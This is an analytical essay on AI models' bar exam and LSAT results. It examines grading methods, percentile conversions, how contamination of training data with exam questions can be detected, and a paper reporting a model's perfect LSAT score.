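Official graders are also trained. Before they start, all the graders in a state mark the same 30 anonymous essays of varying quality. They rank the essays, then mark them, and check that they agree on what a five out of six looks like. The two authors did not report any training or experience in grading bar exams, though they were qualified to judge legal reasoning.

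They also knew at first that they were marking GPT-4's answers. Later they gave blinded samples to other lawyers, whose marks were as high or higher, which makes it less likely that enthusiasm for the model inflated the scores. But those lawyers apparently had no rubric or grading practice either, so both groups could have been too generous by the examiners' standards.

OpenAI took more care with some of its other exams. For the essays on the GRE and several AP exams, it hired one or two outside contractors with experience grading those essays. GPT-4 got the top mark of 5 on some of these exams, such as AP US History and AP Art History, but it got 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams and 4 out of 6 on GRE writing, the same marks as GPT-3.5.

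Martínez takes the English and GRE results as a further reason to doubt GPT-4's large improvement over ChatGPT on the bar essays. The comparison is suggestive but fairly weak, because an English exam rewards style and the interpretation of literature, whereas a bar essay mainly rewards finding the legal issues and applying the right rules. Judging by their MBE scores, GPT-4 knew far more law than ChatGPT, so we would expect a larger improvement on legal essays.

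Katz and colleagues anticipated some of these criticisms in their paper. They accepted that judgments of writing vary from person to person, but argued that the Maryland answers and several reviewers made a large error in their marks unlikely, particularly one large enough to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed.

GPT-4 almost certainly passed. Its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270, so it would have failed only if its written score had been below 112 instead of 140. Martínez estimates that only about 4% of first-time takers score that low on the written half, and he agrees that the written marks would have to be wildly inaccurate to overturn the result.

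The percentile is much more sensitive to scoring errors. If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 48th percentile of July candidates to the 31st, and from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th. An error of that size on a 200-point scale is quite possible when the graders haven't used the official rubric.

### GPT-4's 163 on the LSAT

OpenAI also left out steps for the LSAT, which should be simpler because it has official percentiles and no essays to mark. OpenAI's appendix gives a formula for GRE scores, which multiplies the fraction of correct answers by 40 and adds 130, and mentions a chart for the SAT and an online calculator for AP exams. It describes no conversion for the LSAT, and none of its listed sources for percentiles covers the test.

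OpenAI presumably converted GPT-4's 76 correct answers out of 100 into a 163 with the table for the test it used. According to Magoosh's *LSAT Score Conversion Table*, the number of correct answers needed for a given score typically varies by two or three questions between versions of the test. On a 100-question test, using a different version's table could move a model's score by about two points.

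The percentile depends on the year of the comparison as well. LSAC's *LSAT Percentile Table* covers the testing years from 2023 to 2026, and LSAC last updated it on July 28, 2026. The previous edition, LSAC's *LSAT Percentiles*, covers 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's scores from 2023 have slipped in both:

| Model and score | OpenAI's percentile | 2022–2025 table | 2023–2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 163 | About 88th | 81.6 | 80.1 |
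| GPT-4 without image input: 161 | About 83rd | 76.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-3.5: 149 | About 40th | 34.7 | 33.2 |

A score at the 88th percentile today would be about 166 or 167. GPT-4's answers are the same as in 2023, and only the test takers it is compared with have changed. In 2026, Ku still reported the 88th percentile for GPT-4.

OpenAI's percentiles were probably out of date from the start. They can be checked roughly with a normal curve, using the means and standard deviations in Kelly and Morgan's report on LSAT performance. Everyone who scored lower than 163 got 162 or less, so the cut on the curve is at 162.5. For 2018–2019, when the mean was 150.94 and the standard deviation 10.05, the calculation is:

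(162.5 − 150.94) ÷ 10.05 ≈ 1.15

About 87.5% of a normal distribution lies below that point. The same method gives the 83rd percentile for a 161 and the 40th for a 149, so all three of OpenAI's figures fit the 2018–2019 test takers very well. For 2022–2023, the testing year in which GPT-4 came out, it gives the 84th, 79th and 38th. Real scores do not follow the curve perfectly, but OpenAI seems to have used a table several years old, although it says it used the most recent distributions available.

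### Repeaters and applicants

Repeat test takers raise a model's percentile on the bar exam but lower it on the LSAT. Candidates generally retake the bar exam because they failed, so a model ranks higher against a group with many repeaters. Candidates often retake the LSAT because they want a better score for a competitive school. In 2024–2025, 49% of test takers had taken it more than once, and Kelly and Morgan found that first-timers scored about 1.5 points lower on average than repeaters. LSAC's table also counts scores rather than people, so someone who takes the test three times in the period appears three times.

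People who apply to law school are a stronger group still, and schools mostly look at an applicant's highest score. LSD.Law, a website for applicants, compared the two groups using 2022 figures. The 50th percentile was about 153 for all test takers and about 156 for US applicants. The gap was wider near the top, where the 99th percentile was about 172 for test takers and about 177 for applicants. GPT-4's 163 would therefore rank lower among applicants than among all test takers.

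Ordinary measurement error can also change a percentile substantially. The standard error is about three points, so a 163 could easily have been a 160 or a 166 on another version of the test. In LSAC's newest table, those scores are at the 71st and 87th percentiles. Many people score near 163, so each extra point there passes almost 3% of test takers, while going from 179 to 180 passes only about 0.1%.

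### Why a candidate can miss a question and get 180

On the April 2025 LSAT, 76 correct answers out of 77 are enough for a 180. Ku reports this result for GPT-5 and cites LSAC's *LSAT Disclosed Tests* for the conversion table.

LSAC lets candidates miss a question on a harder version and still score 180, so that they do not lose a point just for being assigned it. Someone who gets all 77 questions right on that version may be better than someone who misses one, but both receive 180, the top of the scale.

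The scale also has only 61 scores, from 120 to 180, while a 77-question test has 78 possible raw scores, from 0 to 77. Some scaled scores must therefore cover more than one raw score. On some versions a test-taker can miss a question and still get 180, but on others a single mistake lowers the score to 179.

In Ku's basic comparison on the April 2025 test, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed one question and Kimi K2 Thinking missed none. By the official conversion, all four scored 180.

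A 180 is also less rare among people than it might seem. In LSAC's newest table, 99.85% of scores are below 180, so about one score in 670 is a 180, compared with about one in 900 in the previous edition. Kelly and Morgan count 173,341 tests in 2024–2025, which would produce roughly 260 scores of 180 at the newest rate. The table does not show how many candidates with a 180 answered every question correctly. Its whole-number column lists every score from 175 to 180 at the 99th percentile, so these rounded percentiles are useless for comparing the best models.

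### Tests with and without logic games

When LSAC dropped the logic games in August 2024, it also reorganized its old practice tests. PrepTest 104, for example, comes from the old PrepTest 27 of December 1998, with a Reading Comprehension section from October 1996 added, according to the preparation site LSAT Hacks. The new tests have their own conversion charts because their raw scores are out of about 77 instead of about 100. Anyone comparing models on PrepTests needs to know which numbering the tester used.

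The April 2025 test seems to be an old one too. LSAT Hacks dates the test's first use to February 2014, when the LSAT still included logic games. This date also matters for contamination.

Candidates often want to convert an old practice score to the new format. After an earlier change to the number of sections, LSAT Demon, another preparation company, offered an unofficial method. The candidate turns the raw score into a percentage, then finds the scaled score for that percentage in the test's conversion table. This assumes the candidate would get the same percentage on the new mix of sections, which is probably close enough for most people.

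For a language model with more uneven skills, it could be badly wrong. Take an old test with 100 questions, 23 of them in the logic games section, and two imaginary models that both get 76 right, as GPT-4 did:

| | Logic games (23) | Other questions (77) | Total (100) | Percentage without games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 66 | 76 | 86% |
| Model B | 20 | 56 | 76 | 73% |

Both models would get the same scaled score on the old test. Without the games, Model A would be ahead by ten questions, or roughly ten scaled points. Kelly and Morgan state that equating makes scaled scores comparable across versions of the test, but LSAC bases that adjustment on how human candidates perform, and neither model has a human candidate's mix of strengths. OpenAI published only GPT-4's total LSAT score, 163, so GPT-4 could be like Model A, like Model B or somewhere in between.

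## Looking for exam questions in the training data

A correctly converted score can still mislead if the exam questions were in the model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so outside researchers mostly have to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers. They have several methods for this, each of which misses some kinds of exposure.

### How exam questions reach a model

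Official LSAT questions are easy to find online. For a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Lost in the Logic*, Malik (2024) collected 413 logic games questions from 18 tests that anyone could read with a free account, five on LawHub and 13 on Khan Academy. Malik adapted explanations for 20 of the questions from Khan Academy and LSAT Hacks, added difficulty ratings and other labels from two test-preparation companies, and published the collection on Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share datasets. The same question can therefore appear in training data as part of a test, in a teacher's explanation, in a forum discussion and in a research dataset. The explanations may help a model most, because they give the right answer and the reasons for it.

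Bar exam questions are somewhat harder to get. The examiners charge for their practice exams, which keeps most of that text off the open web. Customers can still copy it, though, and many bar-style questions are free. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has more than 1,500 of these in its Professional Law test.

Some LSAT questions also leak before LSAC releases them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), which summarizes a Reuters report, cheating rings in China hired people to take the LSAT and memorize questions, then compiled and sold them. The rings also photographed exams with hidden cameras, online and at test centers, and charged $8,000 or more for a nearly perfect score. LSAC suspended online testing in mainland China in August 2025. Susan Krinsky, LSAC's chief of staff, wrote in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*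 that the companies involved are increasingly aggressive and also target other exams.

Theft is also the main reason LSAC went back to test centers worldwide in August 2026. Krinsky announced the move that February in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, noting that remote test takers were about 40% of the total but accounted for most of the scores that LSAC held back for checks. Krinsky also conceded that test centers are "not a panacea", and the use of hidden cameras supports that view.

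There is no public evidence that stolen LSAT questions have ended up in a model's training data. People who sell the questions for thousands of dollars have a good reason to keep them off the open web, where developers collect most of their training text. But a buyer can post them there, and test takers sometimes discuss questions from memory.

### OpenAI's search for exam questions

The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the training data for the exam questions. Usually only the model's developer can do this, and OpenAI did it for the exams in its GPT-4 report.

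OpenAI first removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and GPT-4's training data, leaving only letters and numbers. It then picked three random strings of 50 characters, or about ten words each, from each question. If any of the three appeared in the training data, OpenAI flagged the question as contaminated. It then recalculated GPT-4's score without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

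The search flagged 39 of the 100 LSAT questions, and GPT-4 did worse on those than on the rest:

| LSAT questions | GPT-4's correct answers | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (39) | 25 | 64% |
| Not flagged (61) | 51 | 84% |
| All (100) | 76 | 76% |

Extrapolating from the 61 unflagged questions gave GPT-4 a 169 on the LSAT, so OpenAI reported the 163 from the full test.

Seeing a question in training is unlikely to have made GPT-4 worse at answering it, and part of the gap may be luck. If flagging had nothing to do with accuracy, a gap this large would still occur an estimated 3–5% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because LSAT questions come in groups about the same passage or game, and one misreading can lead to several wrong answers. OpenAI also made the same comparison for dozens of exams, so a gap this large could appear in some of them by chance.

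The flagged questions may also have been of a harder type. A single web page with the rules of a logic game could be enough to flag all of that game's questions. GPT-4 was bad at logic games and got only about a third of them right in Malik's tests. The invented figures below match OpenAI's totals exactly, but in this example GPT-4 does better on flagged questions of both types:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
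|---|---|---|
| Logic games | 7 of 20 (35%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Other questions | 18 of 19 (95%) | 50 of 58 (86%) |
| All | 25 of 39 (64%) | 51 of 61 (84%) |

In this example, exposure helps GPT-4, but its score on flagged questions is much lower overall because more than half of them are logic games. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the flagged questions by type, so nobody outside the company can check whether something like this happened.

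A match also doesn't prove that GPT-4 was trained on the question itself. OpenAI searched for the question and any accompanying passage, but not the answer. LSAC adapts many of its reading passages from published books and articles, so a match could come from the original source even if the LSAT questions about it weren't in the training data.

OpenAI concluded from all its exams that contamination had little effect on the results. GPT-4 did better on flagged questions than on the others in some exams and worse in others. The best comparison is probably a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, where GPT-4 got 73% of the flagged questions right and 75% of the rest. This is decent evidence against a large effect from word-for-word copies, but weaker evidence about contamination in general, because the unflagged questions may include many that GPT-4 had seen in a slightly different form.

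### Why zero matches on the bar exam is not proof

OpenAI flagged none of the bar exam questions as appearing in GPT-4's training data. This is quite plausible for word-for-word copies, because the essays and practical tasks came from July 2022, ten months after the model's training cutoff of September 2021, and the multiple-choice questions were behind a paywall.

However, the search would miss a reworded question. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 post on AI Snake Oil, a blog by two computer scientists, calls OpenAI's method "brittle" because it fails when the names and numbers in a problem change. A bar question about Smith's contract to sell a boat for $20,000 can easily become one about Jones and a car. If at least one word in every ten or so is different, the two versions share no string of 50 characters, and the search finds no match.

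It can also miss partial copies by bad luck. Suppose that a web page quotes part of a question, so that a fraction f of all the possible 50-character strings in the question match. The chance that all three random strings miss is:

(1 − f)³

The search misses the copy about 13% of the time if half of the strings match, and 51% of the time if a fifth of them match.

OpenAI did not search the human-feedback data from GPT-4's final stage of training because it thought this much smaller collection was unlikely to contain any particular exam question. Its results also list the bar exam as 400 questions, which is the number of points, and don't separate the multiple-choice questions from the essays, so it is hard to tell exactly what text OpenAI searched.

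AI Snake Oil suggests comparing questions by their meaning instead. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This would catch a question in which a boat had been changed to a car. But somebody has to decide how similar is too similar, and AI Snake Oil acknowledges that there is no objective answer. Bar candidates also do hundreds of practice questions on the same rules, which isn't considered cheating. Similar questions in the training data therefore matter less than copies of the exam itself when judging whether GPT-4 knew enough law to pass.

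### Testing for a remembered order

Outside researchers can't search a company's training data, but they can test whether a model has memorized the order in which a dataset appears online. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for this. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate the probability it assigns to a whole text. If the order of the questions is arbitrary and the model has never seen them, the published order should be no more probable than a random one.

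The simplest version of the test shuffles the questions many times and counts how often a shuffled order is more probable than the published one:

p = (k + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

Here m is the number of shuffles and k is the number that beat the published order. If none of 99 shuffles beats it, p is 0.01, meaning an uncontaminated model would give such a result 1% of the time. Oren and colleagues also built a more sensitive version, which splits the dataset into blocks and, in each block, compares the published order with the average for the shuffled orders.

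To see whether the test works, the researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. The test easily detected every set that appeared ten or more times, including MMLU's Professional Law questions, which appeared 50 times. It missed all three sets that appeared only once. In a further experiment, detection became fairly reliable at around four copies.

The test is of limited use for the LSAT and the bar exam. It requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which companies often don't make available for their best models. It also detects only word-for-word copies in the original order, so it would miss a forum post about a single question. And because LSAT reading questions follow their passage, a model might assign a higher probability to the published order simply because it makes more sense.

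Malik used the idea in a simpler check on logic games. The check gave the model each question five times, rotating the options so that the right answer appeared once in each position from A to E. A model that had memorized "the answer is C" should do better when the right answer is in its original position.

None of the models clearly did better when the correct answer was in its original position. GPT-4 got 32.2% right with the answer there and 33% across all five positions. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, got 23.5% and 25.7%. GPT-3.5 did about one point better in the original position, well within its normal variation between runs.

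This is good evidence that GPT-4 had not memorized many answer letters. But rotating the options would not reveal whether a model remembered the wording of the right option, because it would recognize that wording in any position. GPT-4's low accuracy is more convincing evidence. It got two thirds of these questions wrong even though they were free online, so any memory of them can't have helped much. That argument doesn't apply to newer models, which get nearly all LSAT questions right.

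### Rewording the questions

A model that depends on familiar wording should do worse when the wording changes. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, on about 100 MMLU questions. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of each question, an ordinary paraphrase and a version that replaced the names of key things with indirect descriptions.

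With the indirect descriptions, average accuracy on the law questions fell 19.8 points, from 63.5% to 43.7%. It fell by the same amount on the ethics questions and hardly at all on the history questions.

There were only about 17 questions per subject, and the published percentages for law are consistent with 16. Six models answering 16 questions give 96 answers, of which 61 were right before the rewording and 42 after. Four or five badly reworded questions could account for most of the difference. Bad rewording is a real risk in law, where replacing a technical term with a description can make a question harder or change its answer. Reddy M and Karmakar did not test people on the new versions, so it is unclear how much harder they were. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model whose overall accuracy did not fall.

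Some of the figures are also doubtful. Average accuracy on the original questions is 61.5% in the results by model but 66% in the results by subject, although both should describe the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, but in Ku's tests it missed just one of 77 questions on the April 2025 LSAT. The most likely explanation is that the researchers' software often failed to read the model's answers correctly.

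Reddy M and Karmakar argue that law showed a large drop because its questions are widely available online. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them. But the rate for professional subjects was slightly lower, at 12.7%, and law is not among the 15 most contaminated subjects they list. Their search therefore gives little reason to blame contamination for the drop in law.

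### Asking a model to fill in the gaps

The same researchers also ran a guessing test. They showed each model a question with one wrong option hidden, told it the right answer, and asked it to write the missing option. There are many ways to write a wrong answer, so a model that reproduces the hidden option exactly has probably seen it before. In a second task, they hid a word in the question instead.

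They flagged 72.5% of questions on average, which is almost certainly far too high as an estimate of memorization. A question was flagged if the model guessed the hidden word or got half the words of the hidden option right. But language models learn in training to guess words from context. And if a bar-style question had the options "Yes, because the contract was in writing" and "No, because the contract was in writing", a person who had never seen it could get at least half the words of one option right by reading the other.

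Exact matches are more informative. The models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time on average. But some options are short or predictable, so even this figure should be compared with the rate on new questions that no model could have seen. Reddy M and Karmakar did not make that comparison.

DeepSeek-R1 again had an odd result, with 77% partial matches and no exact matches. The researchers call this "distributed memorization". A simpler explanation is that their software compared the hidden option with the model's long reasoning text, which would contain many of the right words but never match exactly.

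### Changing the facts in tax cases

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful study on tax law. It uses SARA, a public dataset of tax rules and short cases. Some of the questions are about whether a statement about a case is true, and others are about how much tax somebody owes.

They first gave the models a recognition quiz. Each question showed an original SARA case next to three versions with some words changed, plus "none of the above", and the model had to pick the original. Models tend to prefer certain positions, so the researchers put the original in positions that each model normally avoided. They then corrected for chance with this formula:

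κ = (observed rate − expected rate) ÷ (1 − expected rate)

If a model picks the original 80% of the time when it appears in a position the model otherwise picks 10% of the time, κ is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 78%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 about 63–73% depending on its settings, and GPT-4o 25–29%.

These scores suggest that newer models have seen more of SARA, but a better model may also be better at spotting the unaltered text, because a sentence with a few swapped words often reads slightly oddly. The researchers accept that the link between their contamination estimates and the models' accuracy doesn't show that one causes the other.

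They therefore also changed the questions. Averaged over the 12 models they tested, the results were:

| Type of question | Original | Numbers in the case changed | Numbers in the rules changed | Both changed | Paraphrased only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, with calculation | 93% | 83% | 83% | 78% | – |
| Amount of tax owed | 58% | 53% | 56% | 50% | – |
| True or false, no calculation | 89% | – | – | – | 88% |

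In the tax study, paraphrasing made almost no difference, which conflicts with the large drop on reworded law questions in the MMLU study. The tax study is more reliable on this point because it used 172 cases, compared with about 16 questions in the MMLU study. Current models are therefore unlikely to depend heavily on the exact wording of legal questions.

Changing the numbers did lower accuracy, as we would expect if models had memorized some answers, but memorization may not be the only reason. The researchers made false statements for the changed cases by moving the correct tax by only 1–5%, and such small errors may be harder to spot than those in the original dataset. Some of the new questions may also have faulty answers. With the new numbers, 11 of the 12 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 80% and 86% on the true-or-false questions with calculation, and models of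 such different ability would not normally score so similarly.

The LSAT has few calculations, so the closest equivalent to changing the numbers in a problem would be to change the conditions in an argument or a game so that a different option becomes correct. A model that had only memorized the original answer would still choose it.

### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

Date tests compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its knowledge cutoff. AI Snake Oil reports that on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The bloggers then tried easy problems from different dates in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before September 5 and none from after September 12, which closely matches its September 2021 cutoff. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a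 problem, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

Ku made the same kind of comparison for the LSAT. The newer questions were the 77 from the April 2025 test, and the older ones were 1,037 from PrepTests 150–159, which all the models could have seen. A model that had memorized the PrepTests should do better on them:

| Model | April 2025 test | PrepTests 150–159 | Difference (points) |
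|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 98.6% | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | 97.7% | +1.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 97.2% | +2.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 93.2% | −1.0 |

Ku reports that each leading model's scores on the two sets differed by no more than 2.5 points. Kimi K2 Thinking's scores actually differed by 2.8 points, but it did better on the newer test, so the gap doesn't suggest that it had memorized the older ones.

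Ku also tested two much smaller models. One scored about the same on the new test as on the old ones. The other, a version of Meta's Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, got 53% on the new test and 63% on the old ones. Ku attributes this gap to noise, which is probably right, because the model's averages over the three prompts Ku tried were 61% and 62.5%.

### How much the LSAT comparison can detect

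For a single model, 77 questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit from memorization. A model with a true accuracy of 96% on new LSAT questions would miss at most one of the 77, as GPT-5 did, about 18% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 94% would do so about 5% of the time. Memorization could therefore have raised GPT-5's score on the older questions, 98.8%, by a few percentage points without being detectable in this comparison.

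The combined results of the six larger models are more informative. If the models had been exactly as accurate on the new test as on the old ones, they would have missed about 13 questions in total, and they missed 12. This makes a large benefit from memorization unlikely, though the models may find the same questions difficult, which would make their results weaker evidence than six independent ones. The comparison also assumes that the new and old tests are about equally hard. An easier new test could hide some memorization, but LSAC gives a 180 for 76 correct answers on the April 2025 test, so it was probably not especially easy.

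The cutoffs are also uncertain, because the developers don't publish the data needed to check them. A cutoff usually describes pre-training, and developers may use newer text in later stages. Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, seven months after the test, so its later training could have included text published after the test.

The questions may also be older than the test's official date, which is a bigger problem. Ku writes that no model could have encountered the April 2025 test in training, but candidates see new questions early in the LSAT's unscored section, and FindLaw mentions reports that LSAC has increasingly built new tests from such sections. If LSAT Hacks is right that this test dates from 2014, candidates saw its questions 11 years before the official date, and some could have leaked. A model that had seen both sets of questions might score equally well on both, so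 equal scores wouldn't show that it had seen neither.

Even so, PrepTests 150–159 probably appear online far more often than any leaked copies of the April 2025 test, because LSAC sells the PrepTests to the public and teachers explain their questions on websites. Oren and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single copy of a dataset in the training data barely affected a model's score on it. If memorization explained much of the models' success, they should therefore have done noticeably better on the PrepTests than on the April test.

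A cleaner test would use questions that no candidate has ever seen. AI Snake Oil recommends either writing a new exam each time somebody tests a model or keeping the questions entirely private. LSAC is best placed to do this, because it writes new questions all the time and could give some to a model before trying them on people.

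## The first documented perfect LSAT score

Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 scored questions on the April 2025 LSAT correctly. Ku calls this the first documented perfect score by a language model on an officially disclosed LSAT. The result comes from one run on one test, so luck may have played a large part.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, listed the paper in summer 2026. ICML's page does not name a track, but it was probably a workshop paper, because the address of Ku's page lacks the word "poster", which appears in the addresses of main-conference posters in Hugging Face's dataset *ICML 2026*. It may have been part of ICML's *AI for Law Workshop* (2026), held on July 10, which would fit its subject, but this is a guess.

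### Eight models and 77 questions

The two small ones among Ku's eight reasoning models have about 7 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DeepSeek made both by distillation, training them to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

The April 2025 test has 50 Logical Reasoning questions and 27 Reading Comprehension questions. The ten older tests, PrepTests 150–159, added 633 Logical Reasoning and 404 Reading Comprehension questions. Each request to a model contained one question with its five options, plus the whole passage for reading questions. The basic prompt was "Here is an LSAT Logical Reasoning question. What is the answer?", or the equivalent for reading.

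The models had no time limit, while human candidates have about 80 seconds per question and many would do better with more. The lack of a limit probably didn't matter much for the models. DeepSeek-R1's thinking trace for the question about playing cards is roughly 850 words long, which a model can usually produce in about a minute or less. Human candidates also have to stay alert for more than two hours, while a model starts afresh with every request.

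With the basic prompt, the models got these scores:

| Model | Logical Reasoning (50) | Reading Comprehension (27) | Total (77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 26 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47 | 27 | 74 |
| QwQ-32B | 46 | 25 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 27 | 16 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 23 | 18 | 41 |

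The top four models all earned a 180, because this version of the test allows one mistake. QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 71 questions right with only about a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1's parameters.

The two small models were far behind, and they did better on reading (63% correct) than on Logical Reasoning (50%). They also did better on reading in the older tests, by about 7 points for one model and 16 for the other. The larger models made too few mistakes on the April test to show whether they have a weaker section.

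### How much luck a perfect score takes

Kimi's accuracy on the older tests was 97.2%. If it has the same 97.2% chance of answering each new question correctly, and its mistakes are independent of each other, its chance of a perfect score on a 77-question test is:

0.972⁷⁷ ≈ 0.11

That is about one in nine. GPT-5, which scored 98.8% on the older tests, would have a 39% chance. The next table gives the same calculation for all six larger models, along with their scores from five runs on the April 2025 questions. The first three runs used Ku's three prompts, starting with the basic one. The fourth used shuffled answer options, and the fifth was the first attempt from an experiment with repeated answers.

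| Model | Accuracy on older tests | Chance of 77 out of 77 | Scores in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 39% | 76, 76, 76, 75, 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 34% | 74, 74, 76, 75, 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 20% | 76, 74, 74, 76, 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 17% | 76, 77, 77, 76, 76 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 11% | 77, 76, 74, 76, 75 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 0.4% | 71, 72, 72, 73, 72 |

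Kimi came fifth of the six models on the older tests, so it was a fairly unlikely one to get the perfect score. But if the models' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the six would get a perfect score with the basic prompt was about 76%.

Ku tried 24 combinations of model and prompt, and three gave a perfect score. If we estimate each combination's chance of a perfect score from its accuracy on the older tests, the chances add up to 3.2, so the number of perfect scores was almost exactly what we would expect.

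The other two perfect scores came from DeepSeek-R1, which never scored below 76 in the five runs. If Ku had used either of the other prompts as the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 would have had the first perfect score, and Kimi would have been one of several models that came close.

A perfect run is also compatible with a surprisingly wide range of abilities. Suppose we ask how inaccurate a model could be and still have a 2.5% chance of getting all 77 right:

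p⁷⁷ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.953

An accuracy of 95.3% is the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the perfect run. A model with that accuracy would miss between three and four questions on a typical test. Kimi's 29 mistakes on the 1,037 older questions are therefore much more informative than its perfect run. They suggest an accuracy between about 96% and 98%, provided that Kimi hadn't memorized many of the answers.

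A human's 180 usually involves some luck too. The standard way to estimate what a person would get on another test is to move their score part of the way back toward the average, depending on the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.94 and the 2024–2025 average of 152.7 from Kelly and Morgan, the estimate for someone with a 180 is:

152.7 + 0.94 × (180 − 152.7) ≈ 178.4

With a reliability of 0.90, the expected true score of someone who has scored 180 once is 177.3. Kimi would miss about two questions on a typical test, which would probably put it a point or two below 180 on many versions. So Kimi's usual level may be quite close to that of people who have scored 180 once.

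### Mistakes that repeat

These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, but a model often gets the same question wrong repeatedly.

Suppose two models both get 97.2% of LSAT questions right. The first makes mistakes at random, so it has an 11% chance of a perfect score each time it takes a test. The second always misses a fixed set of questions and gets all others right. It will get a perfect score every time it takes one of the roughly 11% of tests that happen to contain none of those questions, and never on any other test.

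Kimi seems to be somewhere between the two imaginary models. It missed 29 of the older questions with the options in their original order and 31 with the options shuffled. The two sets had 14 questions in common, compared with about one if its mistakes were random. GPT-5 is closer to the second model. It missed 12 questions with the options in their original order and 13 with them shuffled, and ten questions were in both sets.

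Several runs on one test therefore give much less evidence than the same number of runs on different tests. DeepSeek-R1 got only three of its 385 answers wrong over five runs on the April questions, while its accuracy on the older tests would predict about nine errors. The April test may have had few of the questions that DeepSeek-R1 finds difficult, which would have helped it in every run. This is more likely than an improvement from the other prompts, which barely changed its accuracy on the older tests.

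The 11% figure is a rough guide at best. Mistakes can also cluster within a test, since several reading questions depend on the same passage. Kimi averaged about 2.2 mistakes per 77 older questions. If they always came in pairs, about a third of tests would contain none. But LSAC tries to make its tests similar in difficulty. If nearly every test therefore has a few questions that are hard for Kimi, its chance of a perfect score would be lower than 11%.

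Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a legal AI company's test of its own product against three general-purpose models on 200 legal questions. On 40 questions, at least one of the three general-purpose models was wrong, and on 11 of those, two or more were wrong. If the same total number of mistakes had been spread at random, two or more would have been wrong on only about four questions.

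If the same is true of LSAT questions, the four scores of 180 are not four independent pieces of evidence. An LSAT without the kind of question that language models tend to get wrong would give several of them a top score at once. The results on ten older tests are a better guide, because it is unlikely that all ten were unusually easy for the models.

### The claim about human cognition

Ku concludes that the upper limit of the abilities tested by the LSAT is "no longer exclusive to human cognition", and there is a good argument for this. Law schools have used the LSAT since 1948 to find people who reason well, and treat a 180 as a sign of exceptional ability. They judge candidates by their answers, without knowing how the candidates reached them. Kimi gave the same answers as the best candidates, on a test it had probably not seen. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also did worse when Ku turned off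 their thinking, which suggests they were working out at least some of the answers. Anyone who accepts these answers as evidence of reasoning in a person but not in a model should be able to explain why.

Five of the eight models answered more than 97% of over 1,000 questions correctly, which few people could do. This is a fairly strong argument that LSAT questions don't require a kind of reasoning only humans have.

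The phrase "upper limit" is more of a problem. LSAT scores stop at 180, but a person's ability to reason about arguments can exceed what the test measures. Two candidates who score 180 may differ a lot in how well they would handle harder arguments, and so may a candidate and a model. Ku's results show that models have reached the top of the test, but not whether they have reached or passed the top of the human range in the underlying skill.

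Ku also describes a 180 as one of the best-validated markers of elite analytic ability, citing studies in which LSAT scores predict first-year law school grades better than any other single measure. Those studies followed people, and people who do well on the LSAT tend to have other skills that help them in law school. A model with the same score may not have those skills. The studies also cover the whole range of scores, so they provide little evidence about what separates a 180 from a 176.

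The perfect score is not a very natural milestone, because models could already do most of what they can do on the LSAT before one of them happened to get every question right. In September 2024, when o1 got almost all LSAT questions right, the Center for AI Policy was already comparing it with students at the top law schools.

Ku accepts that the LSAT still has a use in admissions and warns that models may do much worse or better on written legal reasoning than on multiple-choice questions. The paper seems to have no published replies so far.

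### The ceiling effect

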